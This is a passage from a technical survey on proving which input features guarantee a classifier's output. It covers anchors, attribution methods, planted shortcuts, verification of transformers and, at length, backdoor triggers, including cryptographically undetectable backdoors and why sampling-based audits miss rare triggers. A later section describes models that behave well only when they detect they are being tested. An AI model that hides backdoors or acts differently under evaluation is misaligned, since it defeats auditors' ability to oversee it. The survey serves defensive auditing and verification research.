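The dispute over Shapley values is partly about definitions, but a solver can check whether an anchor guarantees the model's output. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example with a boosted model that classifies animals. Anchors explained the classification of a pit viper as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. A minimal sufficient reason for the viper's classification is that it has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs.

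Ignatiev and colleagues then checked the explanations for every distinct row of five datasets, using boosted models with 50 trees per class. They counted an explanation as refuted if the solver found any input that matched it but that the model assigned to another class. LIME doesn't return a set of features, so they took as many of its top features as a minimal reason contained.

| Dataset (number of features) | LIME refuted | Anchors refuted | Features in an anchor | Features in a minimal reason |
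|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending scores (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors does not guarantee that its sets have no counterexamples, so these figures partly measure it against a standard it was not designed to meet. Even a set with 99% precision would count as refuted, and the counterexample could be a combination of values that no real person has.

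A fairer test is whether anchors reach the precision that the program reports. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues studied small neural networks that can be written as logical formulas because their weights and activations are all −1 or 1. They used a model counter, a tool that estimates how many solutions a formula has, to count the inputs that match an anchor and how many of them keep the original class. The anchors were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

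High precision does not make an anchor robust either, as the previous section showed for one type of network on film reviews. For convolutional networks on the same reviews, La Malfa and colleagues found that anchors had an average precision of 99.5%, but none were robust. On tweets, 5.4% or 7.5% of the anchors were robust, depending on the network. The anchors were computed using plausible replacements from a language model, whereas some of the verifier's counterexamples may be embeddings that lie between those of real words.

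Sampling also has a limit that better software cannot remove. If the model gives 1,000 random variants of an input the same class as the original, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Sampling can therefore easily miss a shortcut that rarely appears in the variants.

Anchors can also include features that the model does not use. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports a text classifier that does not depend on the word "indie", although four anchors include it. The paper tentatively attributes this to the search procedure, because an exhaustive version of the method would provably avoid it. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) similarly found that anchors often included features not tested on the input's path through the tree. An auditor who found a suspect word in an anchor might therefore report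 a shortcut that the model does not use.

A solver can check any set of features that a faster method suggests. For four of the five datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues needed less than 0.2 seconds per explanation. If the set fails, their program repairs it with the deletion algorithm, testing the features outside the set first, so it tends to keep the suggested ones. If the set contains a ruler, the program tests the ruler late, which makes it more likely to stay in the reason, as with photo 1. La Malfa and colleagues instead add the fewest words that make an anchor robust. They keep every word of the anchor without testing it, so a suspect word in the result does not prove that the classifier uses it.

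### Tests with planted shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Julius Adebayo and three colleagues (2022), is the main test of whether attribution methods reveal shortcuts. The researchers planted three signals (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in training images of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. A network counted as relying on a signal if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the signal's class, and as normal if adding it moved less than 10%.

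They compared four gradient methods. The first uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image, while Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The researchers measured how closely each method's map of the image resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical:

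| Method | Hands: network relies on the tag | Hands: normal network | Dogs: network relies on the tag | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Attribution methods mark the tag almost as strongly when a network does not rely on it as when it does. For dogs, the plain gradient map looked more suspicious for the normal network than for the network that relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

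Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who did not know which kinds of signal to look for, the median rating of a network with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible signals and saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

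Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues criticise the similarity measure in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). In their test with simple shapes, maps of random noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. This makes the absolute values above hard to interpret, but the small gaps between the two kinds of network remain a problem for the methods.

They propose a different test. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a detector to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 140 of these networks. The score is the detector's accuracy on explanations from the other 60, where guessing would give 50%.

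With Integrated Gradients, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on a dataset of flat shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes. It succeeded even on images from an unrelated class that did not contain the signal, where people could see nothing unusual. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the explanations often contain information about the shortcut that people cannot perceive.

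This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The detector had learned from 140 labelled networks, all involving the same signal, and an auditor facing an unknown shortcut has no such collection. Training on altered images may also change a network in ways largely unrelated to the shortcut. The detector could recognise those changes without locating the shortcut, which would help explain its success on unrelated images.

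Later work has found more false alarms. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto* (2025) adds a bright pixel to the corner of every image of the digit 1 without changing the model's predictions. It tests Integrated Gradients, LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values, and occlusion, which covers parts of the image. Several of these methods assigned importance to the pixel, although it is only correlated with the prediction.

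A 2026 result from Bolaños and colleagues is more encouraging. They planted five misleading correlations in audio data to test a method that describes recurring sounds in words. The models learned four of the correlations as shortcuts. Bolaños and colleagues clearly identified three of these, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms for models without shortcuts. Five planted correlations are few, but the result suggests that combining many explanations and putting them into words may help more than inspecting individual maps.

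### Which of these failures a proof would cure

A proof would remove false alarms about features that a model never uses, such as the bright pixel and the word "indie", because a minimal sufficient reason could not contain them. They could stay in the set only if the verifier timed out. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. Adebayo and colleagues' normal networks could still change their output on up to 10% of images when the tag appeared, so a reason for one of those images might correctly include the tag.

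A proof could also help with images that do not contain the shortcut. If pasting a tag into an X-ray would change its predicted class, then by the first theorem every minimal sufficient reason contains at least one of the pixels the tag would cover, even though they show only ordinary background. The gradient at those pixels can be zero, because it measures the effect of small changes and pasting in a tag is a large one. But with a domain wide enough to include the tag, a reason may cover most of the image, and an auditor would then learn very little from seeing that it includes a pixel from an empty corner.

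A proof also does not help people recognise what they see. The participants who judged a network without knowing the signal would have the same difficulty with a set of 300 scattered pixels. People could rarely interpret Carter and colleagues' small pixel sets, which suggests that shorter reasons would not necessarily be clearer.

The blurred background is even harder to detect, because blurring changes thousands of pixels slightly and together, so no set of pixels isolates it. A reason might contain background pixels, but it would not show whether the network responds to their sharpness, their colour or an object among them. Letting the whole background vary would not tell these apart either.

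An auditor who suspects blur can turn it into a feature. Let s run from 0 to 1 and mix the sharp image with its blurred version:

x(s) = (1 − s) × sharp image + s × blurred image

A verifier can then check whether the class changes for any value of s. This query is easy because only one number varies, and running the network at a few hundred values of s would give nearly the same answer. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), image networks often rely on similarly diffuse signals, such as colour casts and background textures. An auditor could test a colour cast in the same way, by making its strength a feature, but would have to suspect it first.

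## Could they expose a rule that was built to hide?

A network learns to rely on blur and colour casts by accident, because they happen to predict the label in its training data. Someone can also put a rule into a model on purpose and try to hide it. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, describe the usual method. An attacker stamps a small white square, the backdoor trigger, onto the corner of perhaps 20% of the training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network works normally on clean images but usually assigns the attacker's class to any image with the square.

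An accidental shortcut is common in the data, so ordinary test images will show it. A trigger is rare by design, and the attacker can choose it to defeat the checks auditors are known to use. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. A model that behaves well only when it seems to be watched may arise without an attacker, and the cue for its good behavior is present during the audit but missing afterwards.

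### What a trigger does to the reasons

Suppose the trigger consists of certain values τ on a set of features P, and always forces class c:

Trigger(P, τ, c): ∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = τᵢ for all i ∈ P) → κ(x) = c

For any input that carries the trigger, this is exactly the condition for P to be a sufficient reason. Dropping unnecessary features from P leaves a minimal sufficient reason that lies inside the trigger. The same set is a minimal sufficient reason for every other input with the trigger, because the guarantee depends only on the values inside the set. An auditor with several triggered images could therefore find that the same few pixels fix the class of all of them.

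The trigger also affects the reasons for clean inputs. Suppose that writing the trigger into a clean input v changes its class to c. By the earlier theorem on suspect features, every minimal sufficient reason for v's original class then contains at least one feature of P whose value in v differs from the trigger's.

An invented skin classifier shows both effects. It outputs "benign" if the image has an ink dot in the left corner (X) and another in the right corner (Y). Otherwise it outputs "malignant" if the texture (T) and the border (B) are both irregular, and "benign" if not.

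| Photo | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 4: irregular texture and border, no dots | malignant | {T,B,X}, {T,B,Y} |
| 5: irregular texture and border, left dot only | malignant | {T,B,Y} |
| 6: irregular texture and border, both dots | benign | {X,Y} |
| 7: irregular texture, regular border, both dots | benign | {B}, {X,Y} |

On photo 4, the medical signs alone do not guarantee the output, because adding both dots would change it. Each reason must also fix the absence of a dot. On photo 5, only the absence of the right dot prevents the trigger, so every reason includes Y. Darwiche and Hirth call such a feature a necessary characteristic of the decision.

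An auditor can miss the trigger even on an input that carries it. Photo 7 would be classified as benign even without the trigger, so a solver might return {B}. A minimum reason is more informative on a triggered photo because it can never have more features than the trigger. If a 784-pixel photograph has a reason of nine pixels when the reasons for similar photographs contain hundreds, it is worth examining more closely.

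The result for clean inputs is more useful for an audit because the auditor doesn't need to have seen the trigger. If the trigger covers nine pixels, every reason for a clean image whose classification it can flip contains at least one of those pixels. At least one of the nine therefore appears in at least a ninth of these reasons.

### When the sign disappears

Both results require a domain that contains the triggered inputs. A small ball around a clean image contains no image with a white square. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) instead lets every free feature take any value in its range, so the domain includes any trigger made of permitted values.

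The results differ in how reliably the trigger must work. Pham and Sun point out that real triggers sometimes fail. If the domain includes every combination of pixels, even random noise, a trained network's trigger probably fails on some of them. The trigger is then no longer a sufficient reason, and a reason for a triggered image may need many pixels outside it. The clean-input result only requires the trigger to work on the image being explained. If a trigger flips 95% of clean images from other classes, every sufficient reason for those 95% must include at least one pixel that the trigger changes.

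That mark is easy to overlook in reasons as large as the 322 of 1,024 pixels that Boumazouza and colleagues reported for one traffic-sign network. A random set of 322 pixels includes at least one of any nine given pixels about 97% of the time. A backdoor raises this to 100%, a difference an auditor could hardly notice, especially without knowing which nine pixels to watch. A domain wide enough to include a white square would make the reasons even larger. Training a network to resist small changes reduces this ordinary fragility but, as Boumazouza and colleagues note, does not eliminate it.

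A trigger that works in any position is more noticeable, but not easier to recognise as a trigger. A 28 × 28 digit image has room for 81 non-overlapping squares of 3 × 3 pixels. If a 3 × 3 trigger works in all of them, every reason for a clean image must contain at least one pixel from each square, which makes at least 81 pixels spread across the image. An auditor might mistake this pattern for general fragility.

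*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates that a hidden rule can also depend on something outside the input, such as the computer's numerical precision. Reasons made of input features cannot reveal such a rule.

### One patch for every image

A backdoored network has one patch that changes nearly all images to the same class, while a fragile network may just have some patch for each image that changes its class. A reason for a single image cannot tell these networks apart, so methods for finding triggers compare many images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes heuristic searches such as Neural Cleanse, which look for the smallest change that forces a whole set of images into one class.

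Pham and Sun turn this search into a proof. For each position of the patch, their program takes each image, lets the pixels under the patch vary freely, keeps the rest fixed, and computes conditions that the patch must meet to force the target class. It then checks whether any single patch meets the conditions for all the images. If none does at any position, no trigger of that size works on all the images.

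They tested 51 handwritten-digit networks, all trained on clean data, using 3 × 3 pixel patches and ten target classes per network. In 455 of the 510 cases, the program proved that no patch forces the target class on all of the chosen test images, up to 100 per case. The 45 smallest networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours each.

This leaves triggers that work on most images but not all. To cover them, Pham and Sun draw random groups of images and count how many groups they can prove safe. A trigger with a success rate of at least 90% would work on all five images in at least 0.9⁵ = 59% of groups of five. If they prove well over 41% of the groups safe, such a trigger is unlikely to exist. For one small network and one target class, 95 groups were enough. The conclusion is statistical only because the images are a sample; within each group, the proof covers every possible patch.

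In one network trained on clean data, with no planted trigger, the program found patches that made the network output the digits 2 and 5 at least 80% of the time. Finding a trigger therefore shows that a network is vulnerable, but not that someone planted the trigger.

### Proof against sampling

Explanation methods that sample would almost certainly miss a rare trigger. Suppose an auditor fixes some features, fills in the rest at random 3,000 times, and always gets the same class. With 95% confidence, the true share of exceptions is below about 0.1%. But a trigger that needs 20 specific yes/no values comes up by chance only once in 2²⁰, or about a million, random inputs. The probability that 3,000 samples all miss it is

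(1 − 2⁻²⁰)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997

The auditor's estimate would be correct but would not reveal the backdoor. The auditor would need about 3.1 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and each additional value in the trigger doubles that number.

A trigger's rarity does not in itself make it harder for a solver to find. In a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, the trigger might be a single path of 20 tests. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program follows every branch compatible with the set, so it reaches this path after at most 1,000 branches. In a neural network, the search may take far too long, but the solver then reports a timeout instead of a reassuring percentage.

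Someone who knows how a sampling-based explainer generates its variants can also deliberately mislead it by building a model that follows a harmless rule on those variants and a different rule on real inputs.

### How hard it is to find a trigger

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, determines how hard the search is in the worst case. The auditor names the positions that the trigger may occupy and a finite list of values for each. The question is whether some choice of values forces class c on every input in a domain A:

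∃τ ∀x ∈ A: κ(x with τ written into the patch) = c

Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ when the network uses ReLUs, which puts it one level above checking robustness and on the same level as asking for a small sufficient reason. The two problems are closely related, but a search for a small reason takes the values from the input and looks for the positions, while a search for a trigger looks for values to put in given positions.

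A verifier can settle the "for every input" part for one candidate trigger, but an auditor still has to search through the candidates. Wurm shows that no method can always replace this search with a polynomial number of verifier queries, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists think unlikely. If the patch has nine pixels that are either black or white, an auditor can try all 512 candidates, but with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 5 × 10²¹.

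The proof depends on the finite list of values. In Wurm's construction, 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", but a search over all real numbers could also choose ½, which stands for neither. It could then report a trigger in a clean network that no pattern of permitted values could activate. Wurm suggests this may be one reason gradient-based searches, which treat pixels as continuous, often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Whether the real-valued problem is equally hard remains open.

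### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

Wurm's theorem concerns the hardest networks, so a particular backdoored network may still be easy to check. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make the network hard to check. The attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which they can use to change the class of any input by altering it slightly.

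Their first theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they exist, the attacker can plant a backdoor so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the model's output differs from the original's. Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find such an input, although they might see from the weights that the attacker has added something. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) implemented such a backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*.

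The second theorem covers random Fourier features, a way of training networks with one hidden layer. It shows that if certain lattice problems, which also underlie modern encryption, are hard, then no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

Suppose the deletion algorithm tries to free a feature, and the only counterexamples are inputs that activate the backdoor. The remaining set is not sufficient, so a sound verifier cannot prove that it is. By the first theorem, no efficient search can find a counterexample either, so on a large enough model the query runs out of time. The guarantee still holds, but the auditor sees only another undecided feature, like the hundreds that large networks produce even without a backdoor.

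In the networks from the second theorem, ordinary adversarial examples may hide the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides. A solver could therefore return many counterexamples other than those produced with the key.

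Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks, whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. Anyone with the backdoor key can produce pairs of very different inputs that give almost the same output. Honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, so no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing time. An exhaustive search could find such a pair, but honest networks contain them too. Finding one would therefore prove that the network has a weakness, but not that someone planted it, and the same is true of the patches that Pham and Sun found in a clean network.

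The results by Wurm and by Goldwasser and colleagues do not imply each other. Wurm classifies a general problem by its worst cases and needs no cryptographic assumption. Solvers could still be fast on most trained networks, as SAT solvers are on many formulas. Goldwasser and colleagues show that specific planted backdoors are hard to find, if their assumptions hold. It might still be possible to find backdoors planted in other ways, or to defend against a backdoor without finding it in advance.

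### What defenders can still do

Poisoned training data cannot hide a rule this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to separate triggered inputs from others, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a detector. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and may have none before the first incident.

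A defender could also check each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game in which the defender must say whether a given input activates a backdoor. The trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker may then modify the model in any way that keeps its output the same on almost all inputs. The defender can win efficiently for any class of models that is efficiently learnable. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. Minimal sufficient reasons could be used for this check, since a triggered input may have an unusually small one, but computing a reason for every input would be slow.

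A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. A user can split a sum into random parts, have the program add them, repeat the process several times, and take the most common answer. The attacker cannot control the result by corrupting a few chosen inputs, because the program receives only random ones. For machine-learning models, the method requires the correct labels to follow a simple pattern, for instance to be close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree. Labels for photographs are unlikely to meet this condition.

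### When the cue is the test itself

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when the input looks like a test and complies otherwise. When it refuses a harmful request, removing only the signs of a test would make it comply, so every minimal sufficient reason for the refusal must include at least one of those signs. In principle, an auditor could discover the rule from the model's refusals alone.

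Many small cues can reveal a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six open language models with 7 to 49 billion parameters for information about whether a prompt is a test. From 16 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in each model's internal activations that separates talking to a user from talking to an evaluator. At the best layer, this direction ranked a real user's prompt and a benchmark question correctly more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions contained no sign that the model took the questions for a test. Asking the model about its rule doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers can train language models to misreport their own rules.

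Benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversation in subject, style and format, so a reason might have to include most of the text to preserve the impression of a test. The internal direction that represents being tested is a more compact feature to examine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An auditor could treat the strength of such a direction as a single feature and check whether changing it changes the output. As with erased concepts in image networks, the result would apply to edited activations, which real text might never produce.

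## Can anything be proved about a language model?

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Before a solver could compute a minimal sufficient reason for such a model, an auditor would have to define the features, their permitted replacements, and what counts as the same output.

### What a reason would have to fix

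Tokens are the obvious features, since they are the model's input. But a name may consist of several tokens, and changing only one of them usually produces nonsense. Using whole words as features avoids this problem, although replacing a short word with a long one can shift every later token. Sentences are easier to interpret but show less precisely which part of the text mattered. If the prompt is a form with fields for name, income and postcode, the fields can serve as features, as they do for tabular models.

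The output to preserve is harder to define for a model that writes text than for one that rates reviews, which produces a label. The auditor could require the next token to stay the same, which means it must keep the highest score among perhaps 50,000 tokens. A refusal can take many forms, so the auditor also needs a program that decides which answers count as refusals. Requiring the whole answer to stay the same word for word is usually too strict, because small changes to a prompt often alter the phrasing.

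Chatbots also usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that handles this by building a tree of possible responses to one prompt. Each run of the model extends one unfinished response by every possible next token. Suppose the finished responses that refuse have a total probability of 90%, those that comply 4%, and the unfinished ones 6%. The model then refuses with a probability between 90% and 96%. This is a proof about a language model, but only for one prompt. A sufficient reason would need such a proof for every permitted version of the prompt.

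If there are few permitted versions of the input, the auditor can try them all. Suppose a model that always picks the highest-scoring token assesses a loan application, and the auditor permits 200 replacements for the applicant's name. Running the model once with each replacement shows for certain whether any of those names changes the decision, however large the model is.

This soon becomes impossible as more of the text varies. Ten free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow

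50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ texts.

Checking all of these texts at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Even with only 20 alternatives per token, there are 10 trillion texts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that if a verifier can only run the model, it needs about as many runs as there are texts in the worst case, because the only exception could be the last text it tries. To do better, a verifier has to use the model's weights.

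### Bounding attention

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others to get a score for each position, and then averages the values:

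weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

output = sum of weight × value over all positions

The formula for the attention weights is called softmax. A verifier starts with a region for each free word, such as the boxes around similar words that La Malfa and colleagues used for their small text networks. It then computes bounds layer by layer. Attention is harder to bound than a layer of ReLUs because it multiplies quantities that both vary.

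Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is at most x − y + 1 and also at most y − x + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1, so the second bound is exact, while the first gives 3. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. Taking the smaller of the two bounds at every point would be best, but the number of cases would grow exponentially from layer to layer.

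Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrite the lower of two bounds a and b with a ReLU:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

This lets them use methods developed for ReLU networks to find a good mixture, (1 − α)a + αb, for each product. One version of their program sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other adjusts all the α values step by step until it proves that the class cannot change or stops without a proof. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so any proof the program finds is correct, though a poor choice of α can keep it from finding one.

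For softmax, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact solution to one part of the problem. Suppose three positions contribute −1, 1 and 3 to the margin of the predicted class, and the exponential of each score can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The margin is lowest when the positions with low contributions get as much weight as possible and the others as little as possible. It is therefore enough to sort the contributions and try each place where the high weights could stop:

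| Positions with high weight | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | (−1 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1 |
| the lowest | (−2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 0.5 |
| the two lowest | (−2 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 0.6 |
| all three | (−2 + 2 + 6) / 6 = 1 |

The margin is at least 0.5, so the class cannot change. K positions allow 2ᴷ combinations of high and low weights, but only K + 1 cases need to be tried. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only the contributions and the range of each score can give a better bound.

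### Why the bounds loosen with depth

A tighter bound has to account for how these quantities depend on each other. If changing a word changes both a query and a key, the two cannot vary independently. In the simplest case, both equal x, a number between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but a verifier that treats them as independent has to allow for products as low as −1. The next layer then multiplies ranges that are already too wide.

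*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each layer rescales its vectors using the variance of their 768 numbers. When the total change to a vector is limited, the change can go into one number or be spread over all of them. But a verifier that bounds each number separately allows the full change in all 768 at once, and so overestimates the resulting variance by a factor of 767.

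Ataei then looked at whole layers, after subtracting the part of their effect that is linear in the input and therefore easy to bound. The theory predicted that bounding the remainder one operation at a time would overestimate it by a median factor of 140. At the smaller perturbations tested, a standard verifier's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

### How far transformer verifiers reach

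Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. From the stated dimensions, the six-layer classifiers have about 9 million weights, not counting the word vectors. One word could vary at a time, within a ball around its vector, and the program searched for the largest ball in which it could prove that the label stays the same. For six layers, the balls were up to 3.6 times as large as those from an earlier verifier. The average times for film reviews, on two graphics processors, were:

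| Layers | Earlier verifier (seconds) | Step-by-step adjustment (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 101.7 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 973.5 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a problem that La Malfa and colleagues' ε-balls also had: such a ball may contain few vectors of actual words.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested even smaller models, which classify images using patches as tokens. One model has a single attention block and distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. When each pixel could change by 3% of its range, their method proved 92.5% of the correctly classified images safe, compared with 46.5% for the standard bounds. With all ten digits and larger patches, it proved only 1.2% safe. For a complete one-layer transformer that recognises clothing, with pixel changes of 2%, it proved 14.0% safe, compared with 5.6% for the standard bounds.

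The most encouraging result for text comes from Ataei, who shows that lists of replacement words can be easier to handle than regions around them. An attention head's output in a given direction is a weighted average of the values h. It can exceed a number λ exactly when some choice of words makes this sum positive:

sum over positions of exp(score) × (h − λ)

Once the word that supplies the query is fixed, each term depends on only one other word. A program can then choose the worst-case replacement for each position separately, and repeat this for each candidate query word. With ten positions and 20 candidates each, it has to compute about 4,000 scores to find the exact worst case among 10 trillion texts.

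But this works directly only in the first layer, where each vector depends on a single token. In later layers, each vector depends on many tokens, so the list of possible vectors can include one for every combination of replacements. Ataei proves that if the vectors, including the query's, can instead take any values within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one head and two tokens.

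Ataei therefore also developed an approximate bound and tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time. When each of five token vectors could change by 1% of its length, the bound typically overestimated the worst case by about 10% of the range over which the output could move. A standard verifier's typical overestimate was 217% of that range. Computing the new bound took about 22 seconds per head with five tokens and more than six minutes with 13. Replacing a word with an unrelated one probably changes its vector by much more than 1%.

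Language models in use are far larger than Liu and colleagues' six-layer classifiers. Mistral 7B, which is small by current standards, has more than 700 times as many parameters, and prompts often contain thousands of tokens.

No published work appears to have computed a minimal sufficient reason, with a proof, for a transformer. Bassan and colleagues follow the usual procedure of checking with a verifier whether each feature can be freed. In principle, this would work with any of these verifiers, and a 20-word review would take 20 queries. But by the end most of the words could vary at once, whereas Liu and colleagues let only one vary, so the verifier would probably leave many queries undecided. In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues extended proved explanations to larger networks, but only to image networks without attention.

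Some proofs don't depend on the model's internals. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues that puts a safety filter in front of a language model. In one version, the system erases up to, say, 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of the shortened versions. If the filter flags a harmful request, the system will also reject that request with any 20 tokens added at the end. This guarantee holds for a model of any size, but it doesn't show which features the filter relies on.

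### Proofs about parts of the network

An auditor can also ask which parts of a network are enough to produce its output. Interpretability researchers call such a set a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits by applying the deletion algorithm to neurons or image filters instead of input features. The program removes a part by replacing its activation with another value (patching), and a verifier checks that the scores stay within a tolerance δ of the original network's.

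They define three guarantees:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's scores stay within δ of the network's for every input in a small region around chosen examples, while the removed parts stay at a constant such as zero.
- Patching robustness means that the scores for a chosen example stay within δ whatever values the removed parts take, as long as the network can produce those values together on some input in a given region.
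- Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous, in one of several senses.

To check input robustness, the program joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs.

Minimality is more complicated for circuits than for input features, because adding parts to a working circuit can break it. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a network adds three parts, x, y and −y, so its output is x. Removing either y or −y alone changes the output, but removing both does not. The deletion algorithm would therefore keep all three parts, although x is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and activations from different inputs can be combined freely.

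They compared circuits that had a proof of input robustness with circuits tested only on samples. The parts are neurons for the digits and filters for the other three datasets:

| Images | Parts, sampled | Sampled circuits that are robust | Parts, proved | Seconds, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
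| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

All the proved circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second each, but most stopped matching the network somewhere in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero or to their average were robust when the verifier allowed other values for those parts.

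These are all vision models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, looking for the fewest components that still give the same prediction with all the others at that position set to zero. In Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two components were enough, or about three in every million. The measurement excludes predictions that the token's own vector already gives and those for which the search found no sufficient set. Each result also covers only one text and one replacement value, and this kind of evidence often failed in Hadad and colleagues' tests on images.

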